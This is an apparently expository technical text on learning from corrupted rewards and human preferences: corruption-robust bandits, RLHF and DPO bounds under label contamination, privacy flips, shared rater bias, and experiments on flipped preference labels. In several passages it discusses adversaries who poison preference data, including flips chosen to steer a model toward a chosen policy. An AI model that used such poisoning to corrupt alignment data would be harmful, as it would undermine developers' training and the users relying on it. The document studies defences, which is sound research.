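Many papers on bandits limit the total amount of corruption instead of the fraction of corrupted samples. This total, C, is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) gives an algorithm for two arms whose regret grows in proportion to C, up to a logarithm, and a lower bound showing that this dependence is essentially tight. With K arms, the regret of a later algorithm, BARBAR, had a corruption term of order KC, while the lower bound is of order C. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the extra factor of K.

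Results in terms of C and results in terms of ε are not directly comparable, because C measures the total amount of corruption and ε measures the fraction of samples corrupted. Changing a single reward by a million corrupts a tiny fraction of a long data set but makes C enormous. By contrast, the adversary in a lower-bound proof in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) changes the rewards in every round by slightly less than half the gap between the arms. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, C is only 487.5, but the corruption fraction is 100%, so no guarantee in terms of ε applies.

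Regret that is linear in C can still be of order √ε per round, so linearity in C is not an improvement on √ε. In the trading example, 10,000 days contain about 100 fake records, each differing from the true one by about 10, so C is about 1,010. The unavoidable regret is half of that, 505, which is of order √ε per round because C is of order σ√ε·T.

If all rewards, true and false, lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a fraction ε of the T rounds gives a C of at most εT, so a regret bound linear in C becomes a loss of order ε per round. The reverse conversion fails because an adversary with C = εT can make small changes in every round, not just a fraction ε of them.

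## Learning from corrupted human preferences

A numerical reward for helpfulness is hard to specify, so developers of language models ask people which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to these choices, then trains the model to give answers with a high estimated reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the choices without a separate reward function. Both methods use only comparisons, not observed rewards. An adversary who falsifies a fraction ε of the comparisons can shift their average by only order ε, not √ε, because each outcome has only two possible values. But the learner has to infer rewards from these outcomes, which can magnify a small error.

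### From choices to rewards

The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward of answer A exceeds that of answer B by Δ, a person prefers A with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Solving for Δ turns a win rate into a reward difference:

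Δ = log( p/(1−p) )

Choices reveal only differences. Adding 10 to every reward would not change a single probability.

### What corrupted labels can hide

A preference label is 1 if A wins the comparison and 0 if B wins, so its standard deviation is at most ½. At ε = 1%, the pair of distributions behind the √ε limit would need uncorrupted values about 5 away from the rest, which is impossible when every label is 0 or 1. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) points out a related simplification. Flipping a label changes it by exactly 1, so the total amount of corruption equals the number of corrupted rounds, which is not true of numerical rewards.

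As with other bounded data, corruption blurs the average by order ε. Under Huber contamination, let b be the probability that a fake label favours A. The observed win rate is then q = (1−ε)p + εb, and since b lies between 0 and 1,

(q−ε)/(1−ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1−ε)

Suppose ε = 5% and A wins 90.25% of the observed comparisons. If all the fake labels favour B, the true win rate is 0.9025/0.95 = 0.95. If they all favour A, it is 0.8525/0.95, or about 0.897. The reward difference is therefore anywhere between 2.17 and 2.94, and collecting more labels does not narrow this range. The midpoint, 2.56, may be wrong by up to 0.39.

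At the same ε, other observed win rates give:

| Observed win rate | True win rate | Reward difference | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.4% to 52.6% | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 68.4% to 73.7% | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 90.25% | 89.7% to 95.0% | 2.17 to 2.94 | 0.39 |
| 94% | 93.7% to 98.9% | 2.70 to 4.54 | 0.92 |
| 95% | 94.7% to 100% | 2.89 or more | no finite limit |

The range of true win rates is equally wide in every row, but the range of reward differences widens as one answer's win rate approaches 100%. A small change in the win rate p changes the reward difference Δ by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. This factor is 4 for evenly matched answers, 21 at a win rate of 95% and 101 at 99%. It equals 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ), so it grows exponentially with Δ.

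For a given win rate below 100%, the error is still linear in ε when ε is small. At an observed win rate of 90.25%, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% lowers the unavoidable error from 0.060 to 0.006.

In the last row, all of B's wins may be fake, so A could be better by any amount. Theorems about preferences therefore assume a limit on the rewards. If rewards can differ by at most R, the adversary can hide a gap of about εe^R when εe^R is small, but only about R − log(1/ε) when it is large. For R = 10 and ε = 1%, the gap is about 5.4, whereas the first formula would give more than 200.

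### Direct and indirect comparisons

A learner who only has to choose between A and B does not need to know how much better one of them is. With enough labels, picking the answer that wins more often goes wrong only if the true difference is at most

log( 1/(1−2ε) )

which is 0.105 for ε = 5% and about 2ε for small ε. The adversary can also force a loss of this order. If A is better or worse than B by exactly this amount, the fake labels can make the observed win rate 50% in both cases. Any rule then loses at least half the difference, about ε, in one of them. So no method of learning from preferences can guarantee a loss of lower order than ε.

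The magnified error matters when the learner compares answers indirectly. Suppose people have compared two new answers, A and B, only with an old answer C, and each new answer wins 90.25% of the time. With ε = 5%, A may be better than B by 0.78, or B better than A by as much. The loss from choosing the wrong one could then be seven times the largest loss possible after direct comparisons. In either case, asking people to compare A with B would show which is better, because the better answer would win at least 65% of the observed comparisons.

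### Guarantees for a whole policy

A language model answers many different questions, so theorists describe each answer by a list of d features and assume that rewards are linear in them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026; first version 2024) gave the first guarantees for RLHF from a corrupted data set. In its model, people compare two trajectories, which are complete episodes of H steps. Under strong contamination, which the paper calls Huber contamination, the adversary may alter the label, the trajectories or both.

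The general method has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function, discard the fraction ε of comparisons that it makes least likely, and refit it to the rest. Repeat until the fit barely improves.
2. Collect all reward functions that explain the data nearly as well.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these reward functions, using an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning with corrupted data.

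If the data cover all features well, the fitted reward function is accurate enough for the learner to skip the second step. The loss is then of order ε^(1−o(1)), specifically ε·e^√log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, this is 0.086, only slightly better than √ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01%, it is 0.002, compared with √ε = 0.01.

Under a weaker condition, a low relative condition number, the data need to cover only the features that matter for a policy worth imitating. The loss is then of order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at ε = 1%, ignoring constants. Mandal and colleagues attribute the fourth root to their algorithm. Finding the least favourable reward function requires the slope of the best policy's value with respect to the rewards, but the algorithm's subroutine returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. The slope therefore has to be estimated from the values for two reward functions. If the two functions are close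 together, the errors in the values dominate the estimate, and if they are far apart, the slope may change between them. The best spacing leaves an error of order √(√ε) = ε^(1/4).

The last result in the paper's summary table assumes a bounded generalised coverage ratio, a different condition on how well the data represent the average features of a good policy. Here the paper constructs a subroutine that also returns the slope, and the loss falls to order √ε. Neither of the two weaker conditions implies the other.

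*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to several agents with their own preferences, such as autonomous vehicles that share a road. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone, and the error is the total amount that agents could still gain by such deviations. With full coverage, the error is of order ε^(1−o(1)). If the data cover the equilibrium and every deviation by a single agent, it is of order √ε. Covering only the equilibrium is not enough, because the learner must also know what an agent would gain by deviating.

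Finding such an equilibrium can take impractically long. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which the agents follow a common random plan and no agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore it. Their algorithm for these has the same √ε rate and runs in only slightly more than polynomial time.

These rates describe the dependence on ε, but the other factors in the bounds can be huge. The theorem for full coverage with several agents contains a factor of e^H that the paper's summary of its bounds omits. For episodes of ten steps (H = 10), this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is tiny. The corresponding theorem by Mandal and colleagues also has an exponential factor, which depends on the size of the features.

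### Corrupted labels with genuine answers

Often the adversary can falsify people's choices but not the answers they compared. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, studied this case for single answers rather than episodes. They showed that under linear assumptions, both RLHF and DPO reduce to logistic regression, the standard method of fitting win probabilities to features. Under strong contamination of the labels, the corruption terms are of order

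ε/(γξ) with full coverage, and √ε/γ with partial coverage

apart from factors for the number of features and the coverage of the policies. Here ξ measures coverage, as it did for corrupted rewards. The factor 1/γ is 2 + e^B + e^(−B), where B is the largest possible reward difference. This is the magnification from the Bradley–Terry formula at its worst. When people compare new answers only with a much weaker one, as in the example with answer C, no algorithm can avoid it as long as εe^B is small.

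Zhou, Wu and Orabona also found that a cautious version of RLHF needs data that cover one good policy, while DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might produce. DPO has the stronger requirement because it has no measure of its uncertainty.

The √ε under partial coverage arises because the adversary can concentrate on rare questions. Suppose it may alter 1% of all labels, and one type of question makes up 4% of the data. It can then alter a quarter of the labels for this type, which is enough to make true win rates of 75% and 25% both look like 50%. Any estimate of the reward difference is therefore wrong by at least log 3, or about 1.1, in one of the two cases. The proof uses the root mean square error over all the data, which is at least 1.1 × √0.04 = 0.22 in that case. If the adversary may alter a fraction ε of the labels and the question type makes up 4ε of the data,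 the same calculation gives about 2.2√ε, so an error of order √ε is unavoidable by this measure.

The loss from bad decisions is smaller. Choosing the wrong answer loses 1.1 on each question of this type, so if this type also makes up 4% of the questions that users ask, the average loss is 0.044 per question, or 4.4ε. This example therefore does not show that a loss of order √ε is necessary, and according to Zhou, Wu and Orabona, the known lower bound is only of order ε.

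Under Huber contamination, the adversary cannot concentrate its fake labels on rare questions. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant of DPO for this setting in *SquareχPO*. DPO usually trains with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the label's predicted probability. If the model is 99.9% sure that A wins, a flipped label produces a loss of 6.9, and this loss grows without limit as the model's confidence increases. The variant instead uses the squared difference between label and prediction, which never exceeds 1, so a fake label has less influence.

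The original guarantee for this algorithm had a corruption term of order √ε. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the same algorithm achieves order ε, so the square root came from the earlier analysis. Their proof bounds the average squared error in the predictions by order ε² instead of ε. They proved the same rate for a learner who collects new comparisons during training, even if the adversary adapts to past data. Whether the log loss has a similar guarantee for general classes of models remains open.

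The results compare as follows, with "yes" where a lower bound of the same order in ε exists:

| Result | The adversary alters | Rate | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, full coverage | labels and trajectories | ε^(1−o(1)) | nearly (order ε is) |
| Mandal and colleagues, relative condition number | labels and trajectories | ε^(1/4) | not shown |
| Mandal and colleagues, generalised coverage ratio | labels and trajectories | √ε | not shown |
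| Nika and colleagues, full coverage | labels and trajectories | ε^(1−o(1)) | nearly (order ε is) |
| Nika and colleagues, equilibrium and deviations | labels and trajectories | √ε | not shown |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, full coverage | labels | ε | yes |
| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, partial coverage | labels | √ε | not shown |
| Weng and colleagues | labels, by coin toss | ε | yes |

The upper and lower bounds of Weng and colleagues match only in their power of ε. The upper bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and the lower bound does not. For R = 3, this factor is about 400. Nika and colleagues list as an open question whether weaker coverage makes a loss of higher order than ε unavoidable.

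Corruption can do more harm to a cautious learner. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a learner that tries to improve the average of its worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. If an adversary flips at most C labels over all episodes, the corruption term in the paper's regret bound is proportional to C divided by that share, so focusing on the worst 10% multiplies the term by ten. The two-answer example shows that a loss proportional to C is unavoidable, but Ni and Lai do not prove that the tenfold increase is.

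### Labels flipped for privacy

Some systems flip labels on purpose to hide what each person chose. In randomised response, a device flips each label with a known probability f before sending it to the learner. If the true win rate is p, the expected observed rate is f + (1−2f)p, so the learner can solve for p. The flips increase the sampling noise by a factor of about 1/(1−2f), but the error still shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows.

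When an adversary also corrupts the data, the error depends on whether it acts before or after the flips. If it acts before, the flips shrink its shift by a factor of 1−2f, and the learner's correction restores the shift to its original size. If it acts after, the flips don't shrink its shift, but the correction still multiplies it by 1/(1−2f). With f = 25%, ε = 5% and evenly matched answers, the possible true win rates run from 47.4% to 52.6% in the first case and from 44.7% to 55.3% in the second.

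Zhou, Wu and Orabona found this difference in their guarantees for RLHF and DPO. Weng and colleagues proved bounds with corruption terms of order ε and ε/(1−2f). Lower bounds for estimating a mean show that both terms are necessary, again apart from factors for coverage and the range of rewards.

### Disagreement without corruption

Clean labels often contradict the true rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them favoured the answer with the lower reward. The model predicts such choices, and they average out. A learner who set ε to this disagreement rate would learn very little. For example, an observed win rate of 70% would be consistent with any reward difference above 0.19, whereas the same win rate in clean labels implies a difference of 0.85.

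Honest mistakes are also less harmful than attacks. If a rater presses the wrong button at random in 5% of cases, a 95% win rate becomes 90.5%, and the estimated reward difference falls from 2.94 to 2.25. But random mistakes at this rate don't change which answer wins more often. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes annotation errors and a lack of expertise from deliberate flips. It reports that an attacker can steer a learner towards a chosen policy by flipping a small, carefully selected set of labels. An attacker who can only add comparisons may have to add many more than that.

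Raters may also want different things. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer the short answer and 40% always prefer the long one. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of 0.41, which describes neither group. Treating the minority as the adversary, with ε set to 40%, would satisfy the formal definition of corruption, but a robust method might then discard the minority's preferences as errors.

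With three answers, group preferences can form a cycle. For example, A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Each reward difference would then have to be log 2, but the three differences must add up to zero. No reward function fits these preferences, even though all the labels are genuine. Zhou and colleagues extended their square-loss method to such preferences. The target is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which in this example means choosing each answer with equal probability.

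### Errors that raters share

Averaging over more raters helps only if their errors differ. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, studied a learner who receives a label from each of M sources in each of K episodes. The sources may be people or automated judges, and their choice probabilities deviate from an ideal standard by at most ω in total over all episodes. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of

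max( √(K/M), ω )

Suppose there are 10,000 episodes and the average deviation is two percentage points, so ω is 200. Ignoring constants, going from one source to 100 reduces the noise term from 100 to 10, but the regret stays at 200. Shi and colleagues' algorithm reaches this order in K, M and ω when the learner knows how actions lead to new states. An algorithm that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can do much worse, with regret of up to order ω√K. A total deviation of 10 could then lead to a regret of about 1,000.

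A small bias shared by all raters still fits the contamination model. For example, a Huber adversary needs ε = 4% to raise a win rate from 50% to 52%. But suppose that raters who checked the facts would choose the correct answer 80% of the time, while the actual raters choose it only 30% of the time because they find a fluent wrong answer more convincing. A Huber adversary would need to control at least 62.5% of the labels to cause this drop, so the model cannot describe it with any ε below one half.

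If such questions make up 3% of the data, the errors correspond to strong contamination with an overall ε of 1.5%, because half of the labels on those questions would have to change. The theorems for strong contamination then bound the average loss over all questions. On the affected questions, however, the learner still ranks the wrong answer higher, and more labels from the same raters only increase its confidence. Detecting the error requires labels from another source, such as experts who check the facts.

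## What simulations and training experiments show

Maity and Mitra simulated all three of their algorithms for value functions, and the robust versions withstood false rewards that ruined ordinary learning. But those false rewards were far larger than any genuine one, which made them easier to withstand than the adversary in the lower bound, who imitates genuine outliers. In most experiments with language models, researchers flip preference labels at random, which is also easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

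### False rewards of minus a million

The main simulations on artificial processes had these settings:

| Algorithm | Process | γ | ε | False reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TD | 100 states, 10 features | 0.5 | varied | 100/ε | 10 |
| Robust Async-Q | 25 states, 10 actions | 0.7 | 0.1% to 1% | −10⁴ | 100 |
| Robust Async-Q | 50 states, 20 actions | 0.9 | 0.1% to 1% | −10⁵ | 100 |
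| BR-Async-Q | 100 states, 40 actions | 0.5 | 0.1% to 2%, and 20% | −10⁶ or −10⁸ | 50 or 100 |

In their 2025 paper, Maity and Mitra first tested ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning with a fraction ε = 0.1% of rewards corrupted. The true rewards were noiseless and between 0 and 5, while each false reward was 100/ε = 100,000. This corruption raises the average reward in every state by about 100, so a learner that stores a separate value for each state would overestimate every value by about 200, when no true value exceeds 10. Ordinary TD's error swung widely with a constant step size and settled far from zero with shrinking steps. Robust-TD settled close to the true weights.

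It is unclear how much of Robust-TD's remaining error comes from corruption. The constant step size also leaves some noise, and separating the two would require a comparison with a run at ε = 0. The false signal also shrank as ε grew, so changes in the error can't be attributed to ε alone.

In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra plot the errors over time and report that BR-Async-Q converges to a neighbourhood of Q*, without giving final figures. But the design determines how far the attack shifts ordinary Q-learning, and the formulas for a mean give the unavoidable error. For a reward variance of 5 and γ = 0.5, the two compare as follows:

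| ε | Shift in ordinary Q-values from rewards of −10⁶ | Position of fakes that imitate genuine outliers | Unavoidable error in Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −2,000 | ±71 | 0.14 |
| 0.5% | −10,000 | ±32 | 0.32 |
| 1% | −20,000 | ±22 | 0.45 |
| 20% | −400,000 | ±5.2 | 2.6 |

At ε = 1%, the worst-case adversary places its corrupted samples about 22 away from the usual reward and biases the mean reward by 0.23. With an effective horizon of 2, this biases the value estimate by 0.45. In contrast, the simulated adversary shifts the mean reward by 10,000.

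A learner hardly needs robust statistics to handle fake rewards of −1,000,000. In this simulation, mean rewards lie between 0 and 10 and variances are at most 10, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most one genuine reward in 100,000 is more than 1,000 from its mean. Discarding every reward below −1,000 would remove all the fakes and shift the mean of the genuine rewards by at most about 0.01.

Robust methods also have smaller errors under such an attack than in their worst case. If the noise is normal, as in the 2025 paper, huge fake values at ε = 1% move a trimmed mean with 3% cut-offs by only about 0.056, a quarter of the unavoidable error of 0.23. The conference paper on Q-learning tests heavy-tailed noise, from a Student t-distribution with variances from 1 to 10, but without corruption. In those tests, ordinary Q-learning became much less accurate while Maity and Mitra's algorithm stayed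 stable, which is consistent with the trimmed mean's better guarantee for clean data.

Some of the runs don't meet the theorems' conditions. For ε = 20%, BR-Async-Q's cut-off formula would clip 240% of the values at each end, so these runs must have used other settings. Another experiment varied the batch length between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. If it used the same 4,000 state-action pairs, even the longest batch had only 2.5 samples per pair on average. The theorem requires more than eight million steps per batch for 95% confidence.

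### Games with false rewards

The conference paper also tests the algorithms on three standard games. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid with holes and gets a reward of 1 at the goal. In CliffWalking, the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff. In Taxi, the player gets 20 for dropping a passenger at the right place. With a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%, the adversary replaces the decisive reward, reporting a large loss for reaching the goal or completing the ride and a large gain for falling off the cliff.

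The adversary could use false rewards as extreme as −10⁹ in FrozenLake and +10⁵ in CliffWalking, but much smaller ones would have been enough to mislead an ordinary average. At ε = 10%, a false reward of −10 lowers the average reward for reaching the FrozenLake goal to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a false reward of +1,000 raises the average reward for stepping off the cliff to −90 + 100 = +10.

Total reward during training is a poor measure of success because a player who keeps falling off the cliff collects many false gains. Maity and Mitra therefore paused training at intervals and ran the learned policy in the clean game. The best possible score in CliffWalking is about −13. For FrozenLake, they computed the learned policy's true Q-function and compared it with Q*. The Q-function for robust Q-learning's policy stayed closer to Q* than the one for ordinary Q-learning's policy.

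These scores measure the quality of decisions, not the accuracy of the estimates. A Taxi player who valued a completed ride at 15 instead of 20 could still play perfectly. The corruption rates are well above the limit of about 4% in the theorems, so the results suggest that the method can work beyond its guarantee, at least against crude attacks.

### How to test the square-root rate

None of these simulations uses the adversary from the lower bound. Against that adversary, the ordinary average misses the true mean by only the unavoidable amount, so the plots would show ordinary Q-learning doing as well as any robust method.

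The lower bound itself needs no simulation, because its proof covers every estimator. What a simulation can measure is how far above this limit a given algorithm ends up. A suitable design, for a process with one state and one action, would be:

1. For each ε, construct a new worst-case pair with the same variance.
2. Run the algorithm against this pair, against huge outliers and against attacks on its particular weaknesses, and record the largest error.
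3. Use enough samples to make the noise much smaller than the bias.
4. Plot the error against ε with both axes logarithmic. An error of order √ε gives a line with slope ½, and an error of order ε gives slope 1.

The pair has to change with ε because the outliers must move outwards as they become rarer. If they stay at ±10σ while ε falls from 1% to 0.25%, the shift that the adversary can hide falls from 0.10σ to 0.025σ, and the error looks linear in ε. With a new pair that puts the outliers at ±20σ, the shift falls only to 0.05σ.

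The second step matters because the pair of distributions that forces an error on every estimator may not be the worst pair for a particular estimator. If just under 3% of the clean values are outliers, all on the positive side, a trimmed mean with 3% cut-offs pulls them all in to the cut-off and is off by 0.17σ even without corruption. This is more than the 0.101σ error that the standard pair forces at ε = 1%.

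The test should also include Lugosi and Mendelson's attack, which moves genuine outliers toward the mean instead of adding fake ones. Their hard case for ε = 1% is a distribution that takes the values +10σ and −10σ with probability 0.5% each and is otherwise 0. Replacing every +10σ with 0 changes only 0.5% of the samples but moves the average from 0 to −0.05σ. A filter for extreme values can't find the corrupted samples because they are now 0.

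For the third step, the ordinary average needs about 200/ε samples to reduce its noise to a tenth of σ√ε, which is 20,000 samples at ε = 1% and 200,000 at 0.1%. Collecting that many is easy with one state, but with 4,000 state-action pairs it would take at least 80 million steps at ε = 1%. Averaging signed errors over many runs would reduce the number of samples each run needs.

A second experiment could check the factor of 1/λ in the guarantee for Robust Async-Q, where λ is the frequency of the least-visited state-action pair. It would hold ε fixed, vary λ and give the rarest pair enough samples each time. If the error does not grow as λ shrinks, the factor comes from the proof and not from the algorithm. The count of visits in the section on learning algorithms suggests that this is the case.

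For ordinary means, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It measures the distance between estimated and true means while varying the corrupted share, the sample size and the number of coordinates. It also plots the error of the plain average before corruption, which indicates how much of the total error is sampling noise. On clean normal data, no robust method improved on the plain average. *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (2023) also varies the corrupted share, in regressions with normal errors. But for normal data the theory predicts an error roughly proportional to ε, so experiments on such data cannot show √ε growth.

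### Training language models on flipped labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared its answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the two are equally good:

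| Training method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO and rDPO were given the true flip rate and treat all comparisons alike. cDPO trains partly on the reverse of each label, while rDPO subtracts the expected effect of the flips. PLC-DPO estimates whether each comparison's label is wrong. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' own method, gives each comparison a weight between 0 (reverse the label) and 1 (trust it).

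Ordinary DPO lost 4.1, 8.3 and 15.5 percentage points. The loss was 3.8 times as large at 30% corruption as at 10%, whereas square-root growth would have made it 1.7 times as large. This fits the theory for binary labels, which predicts no square root in a direct comparison, although the experiment measured win rates rather than errors in a reward.

As with labels flipped for privacy, a learner who knows the rate of random flips can correct for them, but the correction increases sampling noise. At a flip rate of 30%, the noise is 2.5 times as large. For evenly matched answers, the 19,852 labels are only as informative as about 3,200 clean ones. Much of the measured damage therefore probably comes from sampling noise and weaker training, which more data or different settings could reduce, rather than from the bias that the lower bounds describe.

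The two best methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels had been flipped. The original data may already have contained errors, or these methods may improve training in some way unrelated to flipped labels. Luo and colleagues' measurements give some support to the second explanation. The share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped labels equaled the flip rate, which is no better than chance, yet its win rates were about as high as RW-DPO's. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others.

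A single label often contains too little information to show that it is wrong. Suppose a learner knows the true reward difference Δ and believes the label has a 50% chance of having been flipped. Luo and colleagues proved that any rule for detecting the flip errs with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This minimum is about 27% when |Δ| = 1 and 5% when |Δ| = 3.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in two well-known data sets, one of dialogues and one of summaries. They used GPT-5 as the judge and compared each model with its version before preference training. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the win rates were:

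| Training method | Dialogue, 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO, Wang and colleagues' own method, uses a loss that gives little weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions. On summaries, both rDPO and UDPO did better with 40% of the labels flipped than ordinary DPO did with the original labels. They still lost about nine percentage points as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. In both studies, cDPO brought little or no benefit.

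Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used each to pick the best of 20 answers. With a smaller language model on the dialogue data, flipping 40% of the labels cut the chosen answers' win rate against the model's default answer from 63.4% to 43.9%, so choosing with this reward model was worse than using the default. With their robust loss and the same share of flipped labels, the win rate was 58.2%. Picking from 20 answers optimizes only mildly against a reward model, and full reinforcement learning could exploit its errors further.

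The theory assumes that, without noise, everyone prefers the same answer. A learner can then safely set the flip rate too high. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, even clean labels disagree when two answers have similar rewards, so a method that treats minority labels as noise will overestimate the reward difference.

### Flips that follow a pattern

An adversary would not choose labels by coin toss. Luo and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem by tying the flips to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. Since they knew the true reward function, they could measure the estimation error directly. These figures are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%:

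| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Relative error, patterned flips | Angle, patterned flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

The relative error depends on both the size and the direction of the estimated weights, while the angle depends only on their direction, which determines how the learner ranks answers. Under random flips, rDPO reduced the relative error by a third without changing the angle, so it corrected only the size. Patterned flips made the angle much worse, and the best robust method in the table removed only a small part of the damage. This fits the theory, because a systematic error in the labels can look exactly like a real preference.

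*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests language models with patterned label flips, at rates of up to 40%. The experiment uses a logistic model to compute a flip probability from features of each comparison, then reverses every label whose flip probability exceeds 80%. This favours the proposed training method, because that method also fits a logistic model of the flips. According to Luo and colleagues, the method's guarantee holds only if that model is correct.

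Flips can also be less harmful when they follow a pattern. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that state which of two preferences is stronger. Win rates fell as uniformly random errors in these labels became more common. The method was robust to errors that fell mainly on close calls, where mistaking the slightly stronger preference for the weaker one does little harm.

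### Realistic corruption fractions

Estimates of the error rate in real preference data vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Wang and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 40%, citing a 2024 study of preference noise by Gao, Alon and Metzler. When two answers are compared directly, the reward difference an adversary can hide grows from 0.02 at ε = 1% to 0.51 at 20% and 1.61 at 40%.

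Neither range is a good estimate of ε, because noise includes honest disagreement, and the disagreement rate does not show how much of it is honest. Two raters could disagree on 30% of comparisons because one answer in each pair has a true win rate of 82% and every label is genuine, or because everyone has the same preferences and each rater presses the wrong button 18% of the time.

To protect against deliberate attacks, a developer needs to know what share of labels could come from dishonest raters or compromised accounts. Records of who supplied each label can be used to estimate an upper limit. For example, if unvetted contributors supplied 3% of the labels and the rest are trustworthy, ε is at most 3%, however often the raters disagree.
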